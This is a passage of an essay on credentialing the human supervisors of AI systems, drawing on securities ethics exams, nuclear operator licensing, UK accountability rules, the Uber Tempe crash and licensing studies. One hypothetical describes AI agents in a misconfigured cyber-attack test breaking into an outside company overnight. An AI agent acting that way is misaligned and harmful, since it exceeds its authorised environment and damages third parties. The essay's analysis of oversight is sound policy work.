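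These trials show that ethics teaching can change conduct as well as exam answers. But a student can order a bean burrito without defying anyone, and the class has already drawn attention to the choice that the researchers measure. The benefits officer has to notice the problem among hundreds of files, and acting on it may annoy her manager.

*Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* describes a failed attempt to discourage scientists from dubious habits, such as reporting only the results that suit them. If anything, the intervention seemed to encourage people to rationalise what they did. The paper suggests that reforming scientists' workplaces might achieve more than trying to reform the scientists. Similarly, an employer could stop judging officers in the benefits office on how many cases they clear.

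### The securities examination

The best evidence on an examination comes from finance. American investment advisers have to pass qualifying examinations, and the content of one of them, the Series 66, changed in January 2010. People who pass the Series 66 and a companion examination can both sell securities and give investment advice. According to the business school MIT Sloan, NASAA, an association of state securities regulators, designs the Series 66, and FINRA, the industry body whose rules cover trading algorithms, runs it.

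The new version had fewer questions on rules and ethics and more on technical subjects. NASAA's *Uniform Combined State Law Examination (Series 66) Exam Specifications and Outline* (2011) lists technical content including economics and business information (5% of the questions) and the features of different investments (15%). In *The NEW Series 66 Exam*, an online discussion among candidates, someone who had just taken the new version said that law had fallen from 80% of the examination to half. That is one anonymous person's recollection, but it suggests that candidates noticed a large change.

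*Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) used the change as a natural experiment. It compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same location and year, some of whom had passed the old version of the exam and others the new one. For example, two advisers in a bank's Denver office in 2014, one who qualified in 2009 and one who qualified in 2011, would have the same bosses, similar customers and the same local market, so none of these could explain why one was more likely to mistreat a client.

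Advisers who had passed the old version, which had more rules and ethics, were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. If 40 in every 1,000 advisers who passed the new version committed misconduct, 30 in every 1,000 who passed the old one would. That is a large effect for a change in the mix of questions. The study drew on nearly 1.2 million advisers and other financial representatives. Such evidence is rare because researchers can seldom observe both people's training and their later behaviour, as Kowaleski said in Insurance Journal's *Teaching Ethics* (2019).

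Kowaleski and colleagues concluded that the effect did not come only from the two versions attracting or admitting different people, or only from advisers knowing more rules. Selection could have played a part, since someone good at finance but bored by rules might have failed the old version and passed the new one. But the examination also appeared to change what advisers considered acceptable. According to MIT Sloan, Sutherland said that ethics training could make people value their reputations more and find misconduct psychologically harder.

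Experience is another possible explanation. An adviser who qualified in 2009 has two more years of practice than one who qualified in 2011, and may have entered the business under different conditions. Comparing colleagues in the same year does not remove these differences, so researchers have to account for them separately.

The pass mark seems to have risen at the same time. One candidate in the online discussion had passed the old version with 72, while others said the new one required 75. RIA Compliance Consultants' *Recent Changes Regarding the Series 65 and Series 66 Examinations* (2010) reports that the pass mark for the related Series 65 rose from 68.5% to 72% on the same day. A higher pass mark should exclude more weak candidates, yet the later advisers behaved worse. The higher pass mark is therefore unlikely to explain the result, unless the harder technical questions favoured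 people who cared less about their clients.

The study also can't fully separate the effect of less ethics from the effect of more finance, because every question taken from ethics went to technical material. Advisers who had studied complicated products might have sold more of them, and so found more ways to mistreat clients. This would still be a warning to anyone designing an AI examination, because a body that keeps adding technical topics to an exam of fixed length will leave less room for ethics questions.

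The study is weaker evidence on whether AI supervisors should have to take an examination at all, because everyone in the comparison had passed one. It shows that people who passed an examination with more on rules and ethics behaved better afterwards than people who passed one with less. Because the extra rules and ethics content came together, the rules might account for most of the difference.

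Adviser misconduct also differs from most failures of AI supervision. The ethics questions concentrated on an adviser's fiduciary duty, the obligation to put the client's interests first. An adviser who sells a client an unsuitable fund for the commission usually knows what he is doing and profits from it, whereas a radiologist who misses a tumour because the software missed it gains nothing and may never find out. There is no reason to expect ethics questions to reduce such errors by a quarter, and they may not reduce them at all.

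The result is more relevant to misconduct that AI supervisors commit knowingly. A benefits officer might approve refusals without opening the files, or a remote operator might leave a near miss out of the log to protect a bonus. These acts resemble adviser misconduct because someone breaches a clear duty for personal benefit. However, advisers have had such duties for decades, with regulators to enforce them. AI supervisors would need equally clear duties before an examination could cover them.

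Kowaleski and colleagues also found that advisers who had passed the version of the exam with more ethics were more likely to leave firms during scandals, and that their departures predicted future scandals. A regulator could therefore investigate when several qualified supervisors leave the same AI project within a few months. But a supervisor who resigns helps the people affected by the system much less than one who stays and stops it, particularly if the replacement is more compliant.

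### What an examined syllabus could contain

CEN, one of Europe's standards bodies, is already writing requirements for a related job. *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025) is a draft standard for people who advise organisations on ethical questions about AI. CEN finished collecting comments on the draft in December 2025 and lists July 2027 as the publication date, so the text could still change.

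The draft lists eleven competences. Five concern governance: training other staff, managing relations with the people affected, distinguishing ethical concerns from legal ones, communication, and managing resources. The other six concern AI systems from design to retirement, and include ethical reasoning, impact assessment, auditing, and mediation between people who disagree. Ethicists must show relevant knowledge through qualifications and experience, and skills by being able to do the tasks. CEN intends the draft as the basis for a certification scheme, but it sets no levels of proficiency, so it could not provide a pass mark or a harder standard for senior staff.

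An AI supervisor would need only part of this. The benefits officer should be able to tell an unlawful refusal from one that is lawful but unfair, reason about it and record what she did. She does not need to know how to design a curriculum. The draft also assumes that ethicists have time. They advise while a committee deliberates, but a supervisor may have a minute to decide whether to release a refusal, so she needs practice in deciding quickly when to hold a case for somebody with more time.

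BCS already offers a short ethics award that anyone can take, from a service-desk worker to a chief information officer. The syllabus covers why ethics matters in society, business and IT, how IT practitioners should behave, corporate governance, and ethical dilemmas and safeguards. BCS estimates 50 hours of work, which with a training provider means 16 hours of teaching, 33 of private study and a 30-minute assessment. Someone studying alone can take the assessment online, with a remote invigilator, for £110 plus tax.

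The award shows that an ethics examination need not be expensive. But candidates need no previous qualification, and the award is outside the scope of Ofqual, which regulates qualifications in England. Half an hour is also very little time to test 50 hours of study. It would be enough for dozens of questions about rules, or for roughly three ten-minute cases.

The difference matters because the two kinds of question test different abilities. A rule-recall question for AI supervisors might be:

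> Whom must a deployer assign to oversee a high-risk AI system under Article 26 of the EU AI Act?
>
> (a) People with a degree in computing
> (b) People with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
> (c) People who have passed a national examination
> (d) People who can read the system's source code

The answer is (b). A computer can mark this question instantly, and two markers would never disagree. But a candidate could memorize the answer and never think about it again. The question tests only the first of the four things an ethics course might change.

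A case question might be:

> You review claims that a benefits system has refused. There are 60 on today's list, and your manager wants them all approved for sending by five o'clock. Eleven of the claimants missed an interview. Their files are attached. What would you do today, what would you write down, and what new information would change your mind?

Four of the eleven files mention a hospital stay, but the question does not. A candidate who overlooks this has failed to recognise the problem, however well she reasons about the rest. A good candidate would hold at least those four refusals, tell the manager why, and report that the system seems to ignore hospital stays, since otherwise it will do the same thing tomorrow. She might change her mind if she learned that the office had already offered all four claimants another interview.

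Two candidates could reach different conclusions and both get full marks. One might hold all eleven refusals, because the other seven files could be incomplete. Another might hold only four, because every extra check delays someone else's claim. But a candidate who approves all 60 because the manager is responsible should get few marks, since she has ignored her own duty to check.

Case questions take longer to mark than recall questions. If two people each spend ten minutes on every answer, marking a single case question for 1,000 candidates takes about 333 hours of work. A sensible exam would have a short recall section for the rules that supervisors must know without looking them up, with most of the exam time set aside for cases.

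### Disagreement about what is right

Some people would object to any ethics examination, arguing that there is no agreed ethics to examine. Suppose an emergency department has two equally sick patients, aged 30 and 80, and one free bed. Some people would favour the younger patient, who has more years to lose, and others would toss a coin. Marking either answer wrong would mean failing people for their moral views.

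The objection is stronger if the credential is a licence. A government could use the examination to keep out police staff who think it is wrong to use face recognition at a protest. A company that wrote its own examination could treat loyalty as the highest virtue and mark down anyone who would take a complaint to a regulator. Either examination would exclude the people most likely to refuse a bad order.

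An examiner can test whether people know a rule without asking them to agree with it. A learner driver has to know the speed limit but may think it absurd. Under CEN's draft, ethicists should have "a strong understanding of European values and fundamental rights", and an examiner could test whether someone understands the right to non-discrimination without asking whether they approve of it. The questions need careful wording, though, because people with different values can all give the same answer to "What does the law require here?" but may disagree on "What is the right thing to do?"

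A narrower examination would cover only duties, procedures and reasoning. The duties might include never approving a case without reading it, never altering a log and always reporting a known fault. The procedures would cover how to stop the system, whom to tell, and what to do if that person ignores the report. On reasoning, candidates would earn marks for identifying who might be hurt, finding the relevant facts and answering the best objection to their own decision, but not for reaching a particular conclusion on a contested question.

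Some evidence supports a narrow examination. The securities examination is the only one discussed here with evidence that its ethics content affected conduct at work, and it tested rules and a well-defined duty to clients without asking advisers to choose between moral theories.

The organisation would then have to settle contested questions before they reached the supervisor. A hospital's board could decide how its emergency software should treat age, and the nurse would have to know the policy, notice when the software departed from it, and know how to challenge it. CEN's draft similarly describes ethicists as "advisors rather than judges" and leaves final decisions to the organisation's leaders and other relevant people. That is reasonable if the leaders are answerable to someone, but it gives the supervisor little help if the leaders themselves are behaving badly.

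Even the narrow version isn't completely neutral. A duty to report serious faults to a regulator, for instance, puts the public's safety ahead of the employer's privacy. Most people would accept that, and a legislature could debate it openly, which is much harder with a marker's private opinions about fairness. Examiners could also check for bias by giving markers pairs of equally well-argued answers with opposite conclusions. If one conclusion consistently got higher marks, the examination would be testing whether candidates agreed with the markers.

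An examination confined to duties leaves out much of ethics. Pennock and O'Rourke (2016), in *Developing a Scientific Virtue-Based Approach to Science Ethics Training*, argue that research-conduct courses cover only some of the ethical issues in science and sometimes make ethics look like a set of rules imposed from outside. They would teach virtues that belong to scientific work itself. A duties-only examination could give AI supervisors the same impression of ethics, and someone who sees ethics as a list of prohibitions may feel free to do anything the list does not mention. A course could discuss honesty and courage without grading them, but candidates tend to skip material that will not be examined.

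It also leaves out whether the system ought to be in use at all. A benefits officer could open every file, keep perfect records and follow every procedure while running a system that refuses help to people who need it. An examination can test whether she knows how to object, but she would still have to decide for herself when to object.

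## Higher standards for senior staff, and who answers when supervision fails

When a benefits officer objects to a system, someone above her must decide what to do. Her manager sets the number of files she must clear each day, decides whether she may hold a refusal past the deadline, and may be able to take the system out of use. The full examination scheme would hold that manager to a higher standard than the officer, but that standard is hard to define.

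### What senior staff control

A senior supervisor's mistakes affect more people than a junior supervisor's. A nurse who misreads one ranking in an emergency queue makes one patient wait too long. If the consultant who runs the department halves the time for checking each ranking, all 30 nurses may miss more of the software's errors, even if they did well in their examinations. The consultant also authorises exceptions, such as letting the software rank children when the manufacturer tested it only on adults.

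But the consultant may not have opened the ranking program for a year. If she took the nurse's examination with a pass mark of 85% instead of 70%, it would test whether she remembers how to hold a patient's place in the queue but not whether she knows how many nurses a night shift needs. A hospital might then reject a good manager and promote someone who operates the program well but can't manage.

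A higher standard for senior staff could mean a higher score on the same questions, or extra questions about the senior job. The clearest working example is the licensing of American nuclear reactor operators, which relies almost entirely on extra questions and tasks.

### Reactor operators and senior operators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues two levels of licence to the people who run commercial reactors. Its regulation, *Part 55—Operators' Licenses*, allows an operator to work the controls that directly affect the reactor's power, and a senior operator to direct other operators as well. Anyone the plant's owner makes responsible for directing an operator's licensed work also needs a licence, so the owner cannot put a manager who has not been examined in charge of the control room.

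Candidates first complete the owner's training programme. They must also have carried out at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or nuclear reaction, either at the plant or on a simulator. They then take a written examination and an operating test, which NRC's *Licensing Process for Operators* outlines. The main differences between the two levels are in what candidates have to know and do:

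| | Operator | Senior operator |
|---|---|---|
| Written examination | 75 multiple-choice questions | 100 questions, 25 of them on senior duties |
| Written pass mark | 80% | 80% overall and 70% on the senior questions |
| Administrative tasks in the operating test | 4, with at least 2 satisfactory | 5, with at least 3 satisfactory |
| Simulator test | Running the plant as part of a crew | Directing the crew and applying the plant's legal operating limits |

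The overall pass mark is the same for both. Without the separate minimum for senior questions, a candidate who answered all 75 of the others correctly could pass with only five out of 25 on senior duties. The minimum raises that to 18. The NRC also lets strong knowledge of the senior job make up for slightly weaker knowledge of the basic one. A candidate who gets all 25 senior questions right can pass with 55 of the other 75, while an ordinary operator needs 60.

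The senior questions include the conditions in the plant's licence, the reasons for its operating limits, how to get a design change approved, and how to choose the right procedure in an emergency. An AI examination could borrow these topics fairly directly. For example, a consultant should know which patients the hospital has approved the software for, who must agree to an update, and when to go back to ranking patients by hand.

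In the walkthrough, one of the operating test's two parts, each candidate performs set tasks alone. To get credit for closing a valve out in the plant, a candidate has to describe turning the handwheel and watching the stem move until she feels resistance. Pointing at the valve and saying it is closed earns no credit. Most candidates do 15 tasks and must complete 12 satisfactorily.

The other part takes place in a simulator, where up to three candidates work as a crew while examiners introduce faults. The NRC's manual for examiners, *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, sets out how to mark it. For most skills, a candidate starts with three points and loses one for an ordinary error, two for a significant one and three for a critical one. An unplanned change of more than 10% in reactor power counts as a significant error. A candidate who fails to complete a safety-critical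 task loses all three points, and one who does so more than once fails the simulator test.

Candidates also lose points for mistakes that a crewmate corrects. The examiners work out what would have happened without the correction and mark the candidate on that. An AI examination should copy this rule, because good colleagues can hide a supervisor's weakness for years. If a nurse keeps accepting bad rankings and the consultant keeps catching them, the hospital's records will show no harm to patients.

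Senior candidates get separate marks for applying the plant's operating limits. They have to recognise when a fault has put equipment outside those limits, find the limit that applies, and do what it requires in the time allowed. An operator seeking promotion may even pass without examiners watching her work the controls in the simulator. This largely answers the objection that senior examinations test the wrong thing.

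The NRC also requires senior operators, like other licensed operators, to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every three months to keep their licences active. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours on shift under another licence-holder's direction before resuming licensed duties. A senior operator who moves to an office job therefore can't keep directing the control room just by passing tests. A hospital could require its consultant to spend a few shifts each quarter checking rankings beside the nurses.

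Staff at both levels must also requalify. They take an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination in each requalification programme, which lasts at most two years. The licence expires after six years. The practice exercises include the failure of an automatic control system, the closest the programme comes to supervising a faulty AI. Senior operators can get credit for directing an exercise instead of working the controls.

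The retake rules partly avoid the problem with unlimited attempts. A candidate who fails can reapply after two months, then after another six months, and after that only every two years. Each time, the employer must describe the extra training the candidate has had.

The plant's owner may write the examinations, which the NRC must approve, and may mark the written papers, but NRC examiners conduct the initial operating test. This is much safer than the arrangement at Malmstrom, where the crews and their testers had the same commander. The annual tests are closer to the Malmstrom arrangement because the owner normally runs them, although the NRC approves the programme, can ask for copies of the tests and can choose to give them itself.

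Preparing for these examinations takes a long time. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Commendable Effort* describes ten candidates for senior licences at the Vogtle plant in Georgia who took the examinations in spring 2011, nearly two years after their class began preparing. Marking practical tests also leads to disputes. In March 2014, a licensing board overturned the NRC staff's refusal to license a senior candidate from Vogtle. The NRC set up a review team and later clarified how examiners should mark the simulator test. An AI examining body would need an appeals process from the start, because it would have much less experience than the NRC of what good supervision looks like.

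The model has limits. A reactor's senior operator normally works in or near its single control room. The executives who set the plant's budget need a licence only if they direct licensed work, so some people whose decisions affect safety don't have to take the examination.

The NRC has also begun to relax the requirement for some new reactors. Under a rule issued in March 2026, plants that can meet the safety criteria without relying on human action to limit an accident can use "generally licensed" operators instead of individually licensed ones, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*. AI examinations should likewise be strictest where safety depends most on what the supervisor does. But an AI company would have an incentive to claim that its system needs no human help, and that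 claim would be harder to prove for software whose behaviour its developers can't fully predict.

### Securities principals, military cyber staff and bank executives

In the United States, most people who supervise a brokerage firm's securities business must pass the Series 24, the examination for general securities principals. Its 150 scored questions cover subjects such as supervising trading, customer accounts and investment banking. The pass mark is 70%, the same as on the Series 57 examination for traders, so a manager who oversees traders has to show different knowledge but does not need a higher score.

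Unlike a senior reactor operator, a securities principal never has to handle a simulated emergency. A manager could identify the rule on reviewing suspicious trades and still miss 50 such trades on a busy afternoon. A firm may also let an experienced employee act as a principal for up to 120 days before passing the exam. This grace period helps when a manager leaves suddenly, but it would be hard to defend for people supervising a system that could kill somebody in the first week.

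The US Defense Department's Manual 8140.03, issued in February 2023, divides cyber work into roles and gives each post a basic, intermediate or advanced level based on its needs. Staff can meet the first part of the requirement with a suitable degree, training course or commercial certification. They must then show on the job that they can do the work in their own organisation, and keep up their training every year.

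This avoids treating rank as a measure of skill. A colonel who only approves budgets would not automatically need the advanced qualification, while a much more junior specialist who decides how to contain an attack might. An AI scheme could likewise set a level for whoever can withdraw the hospital's software, whatever her job title. The weakness is that standards can be inconsistent, because two people can qualify for the same level by different routes, and an assessor in a short-staffed unit may be tempted to pass someone who is not quite ready.

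Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime does not require a common examination. It began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. A regulator must approve people for the most senior posts, and each of them has a written statement of their responsibilities. Firms must certify every year that certain other staff, including people who approve or monitor trading algorithms, are fit for their jobs. Fitness covers honesty, competence and financial soundness. In 2025 the Treasury proposed making the rules for certified staff lighter and more flexible.

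When something goes wrong in a senior manager's area, the regulator can penalise her if it shows that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. Carlos Abarca, for example, was chief information officer of TSB, a British bank that moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system in April 2018. The move left many customers unable to use their accounts properly. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620, partly because he had not made sure that the supplier running the new system was ready.

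A hospital executive who buys AI software relying on the vendor's assurances is in a position similar to Abarca's. Abarca could not have learned from a paper on automation bias whether his supplier was ready, but a written statement of responsibilities made it hard for him to argue that readiness was someone else's job.

The British approach still has a large gap, because it mostly acts after the harm. A fine five years later did not help TSB's customers at the time, although the prospect of one may make other executives more careful. The approach also depends on the regulator reconstructing who knew what, so executives have an incentive to collect written assurances without reading them closely.

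For AI, it would be sensible to divide senior staff by what they do. People who direct supervisors during a shift should take an extended practical examination like the one for senior reactor operators. People who set budgets, staffing and deadlines should have named responsibilities and a regulator who can penalise them. A short course on what supervisors can realistically catch would also help them, but scoring well on it would be a poor substitute for holding them accountable for their decisions.

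### Discipline, and refusing an order

The NRC can revoke, suspend or modify an operator's licence for a false statement in the application, a wilful breach of the rules, illegal drugs, or any conduct that it considers a hazard to safe operation. Licence-holders must also report a conviction for a serious crime within 30 days. These grounds mostly concern dishonesty, rule-breaking and danger, and do not make every wrong judgement an offence.

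An AI register would need the same distinction between careful mistakes and neglect. If a radiologist looks carefully at a scan and still accepts a false reading from the software, suspending her would teach her colleagues to hide their mistakes, and the hospital needs reports of those mistakes to find out where the software fails. Suspending her for approving 40 scans without opening them would make more sense.

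Aviation encourages reporting without giving up discipline. American pilots can report a safety incident confidentially to a programme run by NASA. If the pilot broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days, the FAA normally waives a fine or suspension, provided there was no accident or crime and the pilot has a clean recent record. AI supervisors who report their own near misses could have similar protection.

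Protecting a supervisor who refuses an order is harder than protecting one who reports it. Futurescot reports that BCS would require organisations to publish their policies on the ethical use of AI, which a supervisor could cite when refusing. But a nurse who refuses to keep using faulty software needs protection before anyone has investigated her complaint.

In the United States, the Energy Reorganization Act bars employers from punishing a nuclear worker who refuses to take part in a practice that nuclear safety law prohibits, as long as the worker has told the employer what is illegal about it. That condition is reasonable because it gives the employer a chance to stop. People who supervise AI would need specific rules to meet a similar condition. "The hospital approved this software for adults only, and you have told me to use it on a child" is a much stronger objection than "this ranking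 seems unsafe."

California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report certain dangers. It mainly covers disclosure, so it gives less protection to someone who refuses to restart a system. A supervisor's credential could come with a statutory right to pause the system while a second qualified person reviews the objection. The rule would also have to set a deadline for the review, because otherwise one nervous supervisor could close an emergency department's queue for a day.

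Sharma expects that a licence would give AI engineers bargaining power. They could leave a large company and show their credentials to investors and clients. Employers would probably pay for engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, and would then have a financial reason to keep engineers out of risky situations.

A reactor operator's licence covers a particular plant and expires when the holder stops working for the plant's owner, so dismissing an operator also ends her licence, and she can't take it to a competitor. Her protection comes from the law against retaliation and from how hard she is to replace, since training a successor can take years.

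A credential for one hospital's AI software would be of little use elsewhere. A general certificate that other employers accept, with a separate test for each product, would make it easier for a supervisor to quit.

### The nearest human

Some people say that boards and executives cause most AI failures. Sharma answers that licensed engineers could refuse their orders, as doctors refuse to commit malpractice.

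In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often blame an accident on a human who had limited control over an automated system. She calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, and in both cases the people at the controls held professional licences.

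Sharma and Elish disagree mainly about how much power professionals have. A licence protects a professional who can see the danger in time, refuse to continue and withstand the consequences. If any of those conditions is missing, the licence may expose the professional to more blame. The hospital's lawyer could tell the court that the nurse should have known better because she had passed an examination on automation bias. Sharma also hopes that professional records will help injured people prove what went wrong. They would, but the most detailed records may be about the nurse, with only one line in the minutes about the decision to cut her checking time.

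Both accounts are partly right about the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car was driving itself at night when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and found that the employee had been looking at her personal phone. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

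The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and did not reliably predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but delayed braking for one second, because Uber wanted to prevent the car from reacting violently to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's original automatic braking while its own system was driving.

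Uber's managers had also made the driver's job harder by reducing the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. The company recorded its drivers on camera but rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and said that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to deal with complacency had contributed. It traced these failures by Uber to an inadequate safety culture.

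Only the driver faced criminal charges. A county prosecutor announced in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. The driver was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and received three years' probation.

The driver in Tempe was at fault, because she had a brake pedal, a steering wheel and enough time to use them, so the case does not fit Elish's definition perfectly. But the outcome still matches Elish's warning about who gets blamed, since the people who removed the second driver and delayed the brakes faced no charges.

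A course would probably have added little, because Uber had already trained the driver and banned using a phone at the wheel. A revocable licence might have deterred her if she had expected someone to watch the recordings. The second crew member might have helped more. Pairs did no better than individuals in Skitka's flight experiment, but someone in the next seat would have noticed her looking at a phone.

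A higher standard for senior staff could have addressed more of the causes. It could have required whoever approved the use of a single driver to show, in a practical examination, how that driver would stay alert through hours in which almost nothing happens. A British-style regime would also have listed the decision among that person's responsibilities. Neither measure would have fixed the software, which needed engineers to allow for people who cross the road where they shouldn't.

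### When oversight makes a bad system look safe

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which reviews 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms because officials can say that a human makes the final decision.

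An examination could strengthen that false reassurance. A minister defending a benefits system that wrongly refuses sick people could say "a qualified supervisor reviews every refusal", which is more persuasive than "a member of staff reviews every refusal". If the supervisor has only a minute for each file, the qualification helps the minister defend the system more than it helps claimants get the right decision.

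Green would require an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate, and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before adopting the system. The public could then review and reject the plan. This puts the burden on the organisation that wants the system, and would have blocked any plan that relied on one bored person to catch rare errors without evidence that people can do so.

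Green's argument is compatible with requiring examinations. A system might pass his review because its supervisors can catch errors, and the agency would then need a way to check that new supervisors can too. But the review of the system should come first. The NRC licenses nuclear plants separately from their operators, and a plant without a licence may not run, however well qualified its operators are. An AI rule could similarly bar companies from using their supervisors' credentials as evidence that a system is safe to deploy.

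### Which failures a credential could reach

One simple way to sort the causes of an AI failure is to imagine the best-qualified person in the profession in the supervisor's place, with the same screen, workload, deadline and authority. If the harm would still have happened, a better examination for that supervisor would not have prevented it. The next step is to repeat the test for the manager.

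The incidents most relevant to frontier developers would involve software agents, which supervisors manage in large numbers. Suppose a developer is testing how well its agents can attack computer networks. The test is supposed to be isolated from the internet, but someone has configured it wrongly, and the agents break into an outside company overnight. The engineer on duty, who is responsible for 1,000 agents, sees unusual activity at midnight and assumes it is part of the test. She would have known otherwise from the alarm, but it goes to a team that works only in the daytime.

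| Cause | Type | What a credential could do |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer misreads the activity | Individual competence | Practice on simulated failures might have helped her recognise it |
| Nobody senior is available at night to stop the test | Management | A senior examination could cover staffing, and a named executive could answer for it |
| A manager skips the final check of the isolation to meet a deadline | Management | A qualified engineer could refuse to start, if the law protected her |
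| The test environment is connected to the internet | Engineering | Very little, unless the people who build test environments also need a credential |
| The alarm goes to the wrong team | Engineering and management | A practical test of the whole team might reveal it |

The first cause is the only one that an examination for ordinary supervisors would clearly address. An expert in her place might have limited the damage, but the agents would already have been outside the test, and the expert would have had no working alarm. An independent check of the isolation before the test began would have prevented the break-in, no matter who was on duty.

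The scheme would also exclude this engineer if it covered only systems in use. A regulator that extended it to her would need to cover the developer's managers as well. Otherwise it would examine only the person with the least power to prevent the accident.

Investigators should be careful with a table like this one, because companies usually write the first account of their own failures. A company may prefer to report a misconfigured setting or a tired engineer rather than a deadline its chief executive insisted on. Both "human error" and "technical error" in such a report can conceal a staffing decision. An outside investigator with access to messages, rotas and earlier warnings could check whether someone had asked for a second engineer and been refused.

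## Whether compulsory credentials reduce accidents and harm

An investigator can judge whether a better-qualified engineer would have prevented one accident, but it is harder to find out whether requiring credentials prevents accidents across an industry. AI supervision has no track record of required credentials, so the evidence has to come from occupations that have required them for decades: midwives, crane operators, reactor operators, railway staff, pilots and electricians.

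### Why before-and-after figures mislead

Governments often introduce credentials after a disaster, together with several other reforms, which makes the effect of the credentials hard to isolate. In January 1987, Conrail locomotives ran past a stop signal at Chase, Maryland, into the path of an Amtrak passenger train, and 16 people died. Congress responded with a 1988 law requiring a programme to certify or license locomotive engineers (train drivers), as the Federal Railroad Administration (1998) recounts. But regulators also required freight locomotives on that line to carry equipment that brakes automatically when the driver ignores a signal. If collisions became rarer afterwards, the totals would not show whether certification or automatic braking was responsible.

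New laws also tend to follow unusually bad years. If a state averages five crane deaths a year, has nine in one year, passes a law and then has five again, deaths have fallen by 44% even if the law had no effect. Places that adopt a credential early may also have more inspectors, newer equipment or better hospitals than other places, any of which could save lives.

A natural experiment deals with some of these problems by comparing places that changed their rules at different times. Suppose one state licenses midwives in 1915 and its neighbour waits until 1925. Over those ten years, maternal deaths fall from 70 to 56 per 10,000 births in the first state and from 70 to 60 in the second. The first state's 20% fall is too high an estimate of the licence's effect, because deaths fell by 14% in the neighbouring state without one. A better estimate is the difference between 56 and 60, or about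 7%. This assumes that deaths would have fallen equally in both states if neither had introduced a licence. Comparing dozens of states with many different licensing dates makes it less likely that some other reform coincided with the licence every time.

### Midwives before 1940

The best study of this kind is about midwives. In the early twentieth century, many American women gave birth at home with a midwife who had little formal training. States and cities gradually began to require licences, which typically meant taking a course and passing an examination. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) used differences in the timing and details of these laws between 1900 and 1940 to estimate that requiring a licence reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8%. It may also have reduced infant deaths slightly.

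At the time, between six and nine American women died for every 1,000 births, so the estimate amounts to roughly one life saved for every 1,500 to 2,200 births. Anderson and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence to date that licensing can improve consumers' health, and the evidence from the other cases here is much weaker. However, states that licensed midwives might also have been opening clinics or training more nurses, which could have reduced deaths too. The laws also combined a course, an examination and a penalty for working without a licence, so the result does not show how much the examination contributed.

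### Crane operators

The most dramatic figures come from crane operation. Ontario began phasing in compulsory training and licensing for crane operators in 1979 and required both for all new operators by 1982. The National Safety Council's *Certification in Crane Operations* describes a study of the province from 1969 to 2002, which found that crane deaths fell by nearly 81%. In California, deaths fell by 80% and injuries by 57% in the three years after certification became mandatory. Both sets of figures were used to argue for a national rule, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, issued in 2010.

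Neither figure has a comparison group. Cranes, building methods and emergency medicine all improved during Ontario's 34 years. Crane deaths in American construction have fallen by about 4% a year since the late 1990s, and at that pace they would fall by 74% in 33 years with no sudden effect from any law. A gradual decline could therefore explain much of what happened in Ontario. A slow trend matters less over California's three years, but one state has few crane deaths, so an 80% fall can mean a drop from ten deaths to two. If legislators acted after an unusually bad period, some of that fall would have happened anyway.

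OSHA expected the national crane rule to prevent 22 of the roughly 89 deaths a year that it attributed to cranes in construction, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA releases final rule on cranes and derricks*. That forecast covered the whole rule, which also tightened requirements on ground conditions, assembly, inspections and work near power lines. Even if the rule had prevented that many deaths, certification might have accounted for only some of them.

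The National Safety Council has since evaluated the rule using federal records of fatal injuries, which give a lower count than OSHA's. Crane deaths in construction fell by about half, from an average of 36 a year in 1997 to 2010 to 17.4 a year afterwards. But deaths were already falling by 4% a year before the rule, and that trend alone would have cut them by about 43% between the midpoints of the two periods. The Council found no statistically significant change in 2010 or in 2018, when the certification requirement took effect.

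The council wrote its report with the charitable foundation of the main American crane-certification body, which would surely have preferred a different answer. The result is more believable for that reason, but it does not prove that certification was useless. Voluntary certification began in 1996, and by 2010 many states, insurers and large contractors already required it. OSHA also postponed its deadline from 2014 to 2017 and then to 2018. Operators therefore qualified gradually over two decades, so there was no sharp change for a statistical test to detect.

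Deaths are also too rare to reveal a modest benefit quickly. If a rule cut an industry's deaths from 20 a year to 15, researchers would need about 11 years of data from before the rule and another 11 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, even with no underlying trend.

Opinion in the industry is much more favorable to mandatory certification than the death records are. In a National Safety Council survey, 68% of respondents who had worked with cranes before November 2018 said that mandatory certification had improved safety on site. But the council recruited respondents largely through a mailing list of about 42,500 certificate holders, and it received only 376 usable responses from all channels. People who have worked for a credential are likely to think well of it, and those who choose to answer a survey about it are likely to think even better of it.

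Operators make up only 29% of the people killed by cranes. Many of the others are labourers near the load, whose safety also depends on the rigger who attaches it and the signalperson who directs the operator. Of these three, the federal rule requires only the operator to hold a certificate.

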